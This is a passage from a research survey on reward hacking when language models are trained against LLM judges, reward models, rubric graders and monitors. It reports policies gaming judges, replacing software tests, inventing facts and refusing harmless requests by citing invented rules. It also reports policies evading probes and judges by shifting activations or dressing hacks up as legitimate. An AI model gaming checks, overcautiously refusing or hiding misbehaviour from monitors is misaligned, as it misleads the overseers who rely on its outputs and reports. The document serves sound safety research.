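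One variant of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but this would not remove the effect, because an accepted answer would still get about twice as large an advantage on hard problems. Developers can't simply drop hard problems either, since a rare correct answer gets the same large advantage and the policy has the most to learn from it. The two sets of problems in the experiment also came from different mixtures of sources, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

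### Blocking one pattern, and what replaces it

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that blocked one known flaw, and the effect depended on which flaw it blocked. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the outcome didn't change because the policy had been exploiting a different pattern. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, and the policy moved to a new one after a delay of 10 or 20 steps.

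Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage. A developer with limited time should therefore patch the flaw with the highest exposure first, and recalculate exposure after each patch.

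The pattern that spreads first may not remain the most common. At the start, most answers are genuine attempts and the judge accepts few of them, so a pattern that the policy writes often can spread even if the judge rejects it fairly often. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's own rate, and the pattern's advantage shrinks towards zero. Only answers that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the worked example, the second pattern would then have a clear advantage, with an acceptance rate of 90% against a group average near 61%.

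In three of the four runs where the winner had the lower false-positive rate of a seeded pair, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the winner by step 300. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing the other pattern, so the winner stayed. Exposure measured before training predicts only the first exploit, so a developer who wants to know the next one has to sample the policy again.

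### Ordinary wrong answers

A simple rule can block the seeded patterns because they contain no attempt at the problem. In Wang's experiments, the policies exploited more ordinary errors. The strongest judge in the main design, with 7 billion parameters, scored the solution about Randy's pictures at 0.82, though its last sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, is wrong and the rest is correct. A rule could catch this error only by doing the addition, which is part of the judge's task.

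Such answers arise in training without being planted. Early in training, the half-billion-parameter policy got nearly four in five of its sampled answers wrong. Of the 64 answers used in each step, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge would accept about 22 wrong ones and 11 right ones at Wang's thresholds, while the 7-billion-parameter judge would accept about 8 wrong and 12 right. These counts are rough because the actual reward was a graded score, but they show that much of the weaker judge's reward went to wrong answers from the first step.

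Wang trained two policies against judges from several model families, in 12 combinations. The smaller policy started with an accuracy of 33% on held-out problems.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
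| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The share of held-out answers accepted rose from 57% to 91% under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Acceptance rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, but average held-out accuracy never gained more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations.

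In Wang's runs with the answer key as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it made no progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so the training recipe may explain why it failed to improve under the judges. The recipe cannot explain the steep falls under the weaker judges.

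A developer watching accuracy during training might have missed this. Accuracy on the training samples rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 24% to 39% under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Wang tested the policies from four of the combinations after 50 steps and found that the rise came mostly from less random sampling. The policies gave their most likely answers more consistently, but those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

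Wang measured the depth of hacking as how far the judge's false-positive rate had risen by steps 101–150, on a scale from 0 (no rise from the starting rate) to 1 (a rate of 100%). Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be hacked less deeply (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also hacked less. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

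Some theories of oversight treat the capability gap, the difference in skill between the judge and the policy, as the decisive factor. Wang tested this by comparing two combinations. The half-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion judge had a larger gap in the judge's favour than the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge, so on these theories it should have resisted hacking for at least as long. Instead, it covered 30% of the distance 2.6 times sooner. A second pair of combinations gave a similar result.

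Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations, which share policies and judges and have only two to four runs each. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge paired with the 1.5-billion policy, solved almost as many problems as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about judges weaker than the systems they oversee. The correlation also covers only judges used as released. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was the more accurate of their two but was exploited more.

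### Rewards built from many verdicts

Splitting a judgement into parts might make it harder to exploit. A process reward model does this by checking each step of a solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter process reward model and found three new kinds of exploit.

In the first case, the policy added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model assessed the added problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the actual task fell almost to zero.

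The other two exploits came from the formulas that turned step verdicts into a reward. One formula gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the final verdict, and the policy learned to break simple operations into needless sub-steps. For example, a failed solution with three correct steps and one wrong step earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30, but splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises the reward to 0.4 × 12/13 ≈ 0.37. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting the entire solution into a single step.

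Rahman and colleagues stopped the first exploit with format rules that allowed one answer and nothing after it. They also used only the reward model's final verdict as the reward. With these constraints and a reward model that explained its verdict on every step, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when an answer key supplied the reward. So a learned reward with the right constraints can sometimes beat a correct but sparser one. The margin calls for some caution because two of the benchmarks are competition papers, and on each of them the difference is a single question.

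A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria for one prompt, and the reward usually depends on how many the judge thinks a response meets. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rubric judge known biases to watch a policy find them. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set format. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

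When hacking began depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good work. Over the first 60 steps, Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers. In the two settings where it was clearly rarer in successful answers, hacking began after step 450. Where the odds were about equal, it began around step 100. Their explanation is that training for real quality also reinforces the features that accompany it. Exposure would then not be the only factor, because the policy can become more likely to produce a pattern before it gains anything from the pattern itself. But the evidence is a correlation over six runs, and the features' starting frequencies also differed.

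The habit then grew faster when the policy could produce it more easily. When asked directly, the policy produced the set format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus had little effect on its pace. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

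Rubric judges also have errors that nobody introduced deliberately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

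The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted statements that were only roughly on topic.

A better judge also can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while evaluators without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

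Both teams looked for ways to detect hacking in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. Under the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's reward kept rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. Its estimate differed from the reference step by an average of 20 steps over six runs, with most of the error coming from one run. Two simpler monitors that read answers one step at a time detected no hacking in three of the six runs.

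### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons through a response before scoring it. They used general chat requests, took GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard, and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Judges that scored without reasoning first, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all led to severe over-optimisation. The larger ones only delayed it, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

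Judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before judging only appeared to solve the problem. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the best-scoring policy, and all of them refused harmless requests by citing an invented rule. Each output also included a favourable assessment of its own refusal.

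The gold score had become as misleading as the proxy score. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this trick did not help. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well, so success on this scale may depend on the starting model. One would expect a pattern with low exposure to produce this slow start and steep climb, although Liu and colleagues did not measure propensities.

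A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set gave little indication of whether training would exploit its errors. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, and the policy trained against it got low scores from the gold judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, and the policy trained against it fooled the gold judge as well.

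### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used policies with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The basic mechanism should not depend on size, since any policy-gradient algorithm can reinforce only answers that have been sampled and rewarded. Some direct evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as at 7 billion, the share of unjustified new credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

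Larger judges can also be fooled, as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 were by the 8-billion-parameter policy. But the flaws differ from model to model. Among the newer models that Lyu and colleagues audited, one with 35 billion parameters rejected nearly all the empty patterns but accepted one of them on 85% of problems. Another, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

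The numerical results carry over least well. The exposure threshold of 1.92 comes from one policy, 14 known patterns and runs of 300 steps. In the main runs, seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. A larger policy will have different propensities, and it can probably produce patterns that are difficult for a small one, such as the strict format that slowed the 4-billion-parameter model. It may also find flaws that are not on the audit's list, and the audit cannot calculate exposure for those.

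## Errors that judges share and pass on

A second judge may reject outputs that exploit the first, so developers often average the scores of several judges or let them vote. This helps less when the judges' errors are correlated, meaning that the judges tend to err on the same outputs and in the same direction.

Suppose n judges score an output, each score contains an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

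[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, five judges cut the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.6, they cut it only to 0.68σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.6σ². The effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent ones that would do equally well, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation, ρ, could raise that number to at most 1/ρ, or 1.7. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to majority votes, where a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

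Judges whose errors have a low average correlation can still share a serious flaw. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of outputs but only 30% of the time on the rest, and the judges err independently within each group. A single judge is right 75% of the time. A very large jury is right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so its accuracy levels off at 90%. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a jury grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

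The correlation in this example is only 0.12. But if the second group consists of bad outputs that the judges tend to accept, training will push the policy towards producing them. The large jury is then a worse overseer than a single judge, which would still reject 30% of those outputs.

### How alike the errors are

Judges' measured error correlations are high enough to make most of a jury redundant. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove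 their shared errors.

Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that were each made of copies of one Qwen3 model. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. But that judge was right less than half the time, so independent votes would not have helped either.

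A jury may also do no better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weak members could explain part of the jury's shortfall, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a different type of judge that the paper calls a decision model. The median verdict of three LLM judges repeated 82 of 83 errors that Jev made with confidence.

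*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of shared errors in the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, because some wrong options are plausible to almost anyone. But agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even from different developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct.

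Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with κ_p, a relative of Cohen's kappa that corrects observed agreement for chance. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models kept their accuracies but their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, κ_p is 0.42.

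Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing reference answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but 67% of those from a larger, more accurate Llama model. Using a judge from another developer therefore removes only part of the favouritism. Among 130 open models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but nothing in the high correlations among the juries of 2026 suggests that the problem has gone away.

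### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers met the same limit earlier, when they combined reward models to try to prevent over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger model as the gold standard. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0, so the last two rules remove the benefit of exploiting one model's error. If all five mistakenly give it 6, every rule returns 6.

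With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean over-optimised when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In PPO training, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to avoid over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preference labels from people. They compared ensembles of reward models built on the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the win rate against the original policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble sharing a pretrained model and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

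Even the more varied ensembles did not stop policies from developing five habits. In one case, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after training about half of the policy's answers were. In another, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the preference data, into a region where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong direction, an error that disagreement between members cannot reveal.

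Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got about the same gold reward from one model with three output layers as from three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes how other teams averaged the weights of several reward models or fitted small adapters to a common one. These methods do not correct errors that come from the shared pretrained model.

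### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers, and Yue and Vance found that a policy may learn a rule of its own from this tendency. Across 814 runs, they trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

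The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with its threshold set to accept only 35% of answers, rejected eleven of the twelve. Before training, the policy could also name 187 former-state capitals that were not in the training set. After training, it refused to give 98% of them, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before. Training had not erased the answers, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

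Some of the loss came from strictness alone. About 83% of the Llama policy's answers were right, so a grader that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. When rejections were random but produced a similar rate of abstention, the policy lost about half of the former-state capitals.

To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The Llama policy refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Each figure averages three runs, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

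Overall abstention on new questions was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so a developer watching that number would not have noticed the problem. Comparing accuracy with that of policies trained by other strict graders would not have revealed it either. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for those trained with equally strict random rejections, so the judges mainly changed which answers the policies withheld.

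A jury of five judges, deciding by majority, still had the fault. The jury was better than any of its members at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so combining them removed some noise. But the members had low confidence in the same capitals, and at the 35% setting the jury rejected ten of the Llama policy's twelve answers.

| Source of the reward | Capitals refused, Qwen policy | Capitals refused, Llama policy |
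|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen judge shown the reference answer | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own majority answer | 9% | 11% |

A more lenient jury rejected only four of the Llama policy's twelve answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with it. The default threshold avoids the blind spot but leads to more wrong answers, because the policy hardly learns to abstain.

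### Why the doubt spreads and single verdicts do not

During training, a policy can learn to repeat a particular wrong answer that the judge rewards. On a new question, it can use only the question and its own knowledge, without the judge. A verdict on one answer provides no information about other questions. But when the judge rejects several answers to the same recognisable kind of question, the rejections push the policy in the same direction, so it can learn a rule and apply it to every question of that kind.

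Yue and Vance tested this by choosing which errors a grader made, then dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions. The ratio was about 0.8 when the grader rejected right answers to certain types of question, such as those asking for a person's occupation. It was close to zero when the grader rejected answers to a random half of the questions of each type, which left no pattern to recognise, and when it rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers.

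A policy can learn a cruder rule than the one its judge applies. An OLMo judge rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of its correct answers about present-day capitals. The policy trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

The form of an answer also carries over to new questions, because a policy can use the same form on any question. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The empty patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since a policy can add an unsupported claim to be correct to its answer to any problem.

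A grader's information about individual answers hardly carries over to new questions. Some policies were trained with the answer key, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, or with a judge that saw the reference answer. They corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than policies trained without that information.

Yue and Vance therefore tried a reward that needs no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over two policies and three question sets, the result was 0.2 points lower than training with the real answer key (on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Unlike the self-judging model in Zhou's experiment, the policy could not influence these verdicts, because they were fixed before training.

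The method fails where a policy is confidently wrong. On one of the six combinations, answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and the result was 3.4 points below the answer key's. A stricter vote cutoff fixed this, but choosing the cutoff requires some labelled questions. Better graders still gave better results than the policy's own vote, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that had the reference.

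These findings cover only short factual answers and policies that a KL penalty kept close to their starting point. In a first check on open-ended requests, the judges' wrongful rejections did not cluster by category, so Yue and Vance could not test whether the effect occurs there.

### What would make errors independent

Training judges on different data is the most direct remedy for shared errors, but the evidence for it is modest. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles improved when their members came from separate pretraining runs, although every run used the same web text. Judges from different developers presumably differ more in their data, yet in Yue and Vance's study, four judges from four laboratories shared most of their wrongful rejections. Judges whose training data barely overlap might do better, but none of these experiments included them.

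There is stronger support for giving judges different inputs. When the Qwen judge that lost whole categories saw the reference answer and used its default threshold, the policies lost no capitals. When the same judge saw the reference but was forced to accept only 35% of answers, it had to reject correct answers of some kind, and the policies again refused to name many former-state capitals. These results do not measure whether two judges with different inputs make independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that mixing model families did not restore independence when every judge had the same prompt.

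Checks that do not rely on a model can make different errors from a judge, which is why Huang and colleagues' policy improved when a small judge rechecked the answers that a program had rejected. Such checks can still reject many right answers. On one of Yue and Vance's question sets, matching against the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because they were worded differently. These rejections were spread over all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to everything.

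People may make more independent errors than models do, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. The human figures come from other questions and compare people with each other, not with models. A reviewer who errs independently of other reviewers may still be convinced by the same false answers as the judge. Measuring that overlap requires gold labels for outputs that both the judge and the reviewer have assessed.

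## Penalising bad behaviour with a monitor during training

The judges described so far supplied the whole reward. A monitor can have a smaller job, in which the reward comes from elsewhere, such as a set of software tests, and the monitor corrects it where it has a loophole. A response that sets off the monitor then earns less:

reward = task reward − λ × alarm

Here the alarm is 1 if the monitor's score is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The developer can also drop flagged responses from training, which is called screening. The monitor's false positives lead to penalties for harmless responses, while any cheating response it misses keeps its full reward.

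Training can defeat a monitor in two ways. The policy may shift towards cheats that the monitor already missed before training, or it may learn something new that lowers the monitor's accuracy. For a frozen judge that reads only text, that has to be a different way of writing, because the judge treats the same text the same way throughout training. A probe reads the policy's internal activations, which change with the weights, so the same text can set off a probe at the start of training but not at the end.

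### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on three tasks where it learned to exploit a flaw in the reward without being prompted. They ran each configuration ten times, each with the training data in a different order. The model answered without first writing out its reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its activations.

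In the coding task, a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but it could replace the tests with its own. In the medical task, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Half of the patients hinted at a wrong diagnosis. In the third task, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counting double. It learned to invent facts, and its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while the share of its claims that a Wikipedia extract supported fell from 23% to 11%.

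For each task, Wong and colleagues tried two monitors. One was a probe trained on related data from outside the task, such as examples of deception for the coding task. The other was a 235-billion-parameter LLM judge whose instructions described cheating in general but did not mention the loophole. On sample coding responses, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Each alarm carried a 3-point penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution.

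Without a monitor, hacks outnumbered correct solutions to the coding task by the end of all ten runs. With either monitor, they still did in most runs. The policies trained with the judge finished slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe finished slightly worse. Both groups were much worse than policies trained without the loophole.

### What a monitor with random errors can do

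Wong and colleagues tested whether the monitors were too inaccurate by building artificial ones that used the true labels but flipped some of them at random. A policy cannot exploit such errors, because they follow no pattern. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the policy learned about programming.

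The 90% monitor works because it makes hacking earn less on average than an honest attempt. A hack earns 3.5 points for passing the tests and compiling, then loses 3 points nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.8 on average. Around the time hacking usually takes off, about 35% of honest attempts succeed, so an honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points on average before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, and the 3-point penalty reduces that average to about 1.25.

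The comparison can be made general. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, and the monitor is right with probability a about hacks and honest attempts alike, honesty pays better when

3s + 0.5 − 3(1 − a) > 3.5 − 3a

which simplifies to a > 1 − s/2. With s at 35%, the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time. A 70% monitor falls short, since a hack is then worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65. In the simulations, suppression did improve with accuracy, so the 70% monitor's respectable showing is partly a measure of how badly the real ones did.

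For a real monitor, this formula should use the catch rate for each style of hack rather than the average accuracy. If the monitor catches most hacks but only a tenth of those in one style, a hack in that style is worth 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 points, so training favours that style.

### How the policies got past the monitors

The policies first exploited the probe's existing errors and started to change their activations only after hacking had become common. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the same response through the trained model and the original model, then subtracting the original's probe score from the trained model's. The difference, which they call representation drift, averaged −0.24 on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. Earlier studies had found such drift when the probe supplied most of the reward or when training followed the probe's gradient directly. Wong and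 colleagues found it with an ordinary penalty, where the probe affected the policy only by lowering its reward.

Wong and colleagues trained a better probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs of the coding task itself, which made it 93.5% accurate, and then used it as a penalty. When they repeated those three runs with the data in the same order, no run hacked and the activations didn't drift. In seven runs with a new data order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. To get a probe that the policy doesn't learn to evade, a developer would apparently have to do each training run twice, which is too expensive for most real systems.

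Drift can also occur when there is no hacking to hide. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never began hacking, but the probe at first flagged about 60% of its responses. The policy learned to change its activations to avoid these false alarms, and they almost disappeared. This made the probe more accurate on the training data. But when Wong and colleagues then tested it on known hacks, it caught 48% of them, compared with 89% before the run. A developer who saw no hacking and few alarms would have had little warning of this decline.

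The policies got past the judge by making hacks look legitimate, mainly through explanations and the appearance of proper testing. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge, even though the judge had instructions not to take explanations at face value. Each of these habits correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single habit accounts for them.

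Four judges had roughly similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Policies trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the original judge. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped one model and made another worse.

### How strong the penalty should be

A weak penalty does not prevent hacking. When Wong and colleagues halved the penalty or made the monitor less sensitive, the policies hacked without first evading the monitor and were occasionally penalised. Across configurations, the share of runs with hacking fell as the monitor's penalties grew relative to the rest of the reward (r = −0.65).

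The policy learns more about the monitor when the penalty is strong. Larger penalties were associated with more representation drift, though the correlation was weaker (r = −0.24). The worst results came from a penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to 6 points. Under this scheme, a genuine but incorrect solution with a probe score of 0.5 is penalised 3 points, for a total of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, while a blank response receives 0. GRPO compares responses within a group, so it reinforces the blank one. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote empty or meaningless answers.

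Screening reveals much less about the monitor than a penalty does, because a flagged response has no effect on the policy's reward and so does not directly teach the policy what triggers the monitor. With probes, screening eliminated representation drift, but the policies could still exploit the probe's existing errors, and some did. Screening did not help with judges.

Even perfect screening can fail if the definition of bad behaviour is too narrow. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack from training, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Their label covered only responses that replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training with full reward, so the model still learned to replace the tests. Removing hacks also only avoided reinforcing them, whereas a penalty would have trained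 the model against them.

### Easier problems and better designs

Wong and colleagues also made the coding problems easier, so that the untrained model solved 49% of them instead of 20%. Without any monitor, hacking then occurred in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking. They probably helped because GRPO gives a rare hack less of an advantage on easy problems, which is also what protected Lyu and colleagues' judges. Easier problems also help when there is a monitor, because the accuracy it needs to make honesty earn more reward than hacking, 1 − s/2, drops from 90% to about 75%.

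Wong and colleagues then combined what they had learned on the medical and biography tasks. They used easier problems, more sensitive monitors and, where it helped, a stronger judge. They also used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table compares the hacking rates with those of unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | First design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
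| Medical, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The biography probe did poorly because it detected only about 30% of the invented facts that arose during the model's training, compared with 68% in the probe's own training data. The biography judge needed both greater sensitivity and a stronger model.

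The improved medical probe caught 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the harmless ones, up from 10%. That false-alarm rate is too high for a released product. In training, a false alarm only wastes a sample, so this kind of monitor is more practical there.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds using labelled examples of the hack they wanted to stop, and a developer who has such examples can often repair the reward directly. Repairing the reward also works better. When the policy trained on a reward without the loophole, 49% of the claims in the biographies were correct, compared with 32% with the best judge. All the results come from one small model.

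### Monitors that read the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat that the answer alone would not reveal. The best-known evidence against penalising such plans comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025). As Wong and colleagues summarise it, a penalty based on the chain of thought can leave the cheating in place and teach the model to hide its reasoning. The monitor is then less able to detect the cheating that remains.

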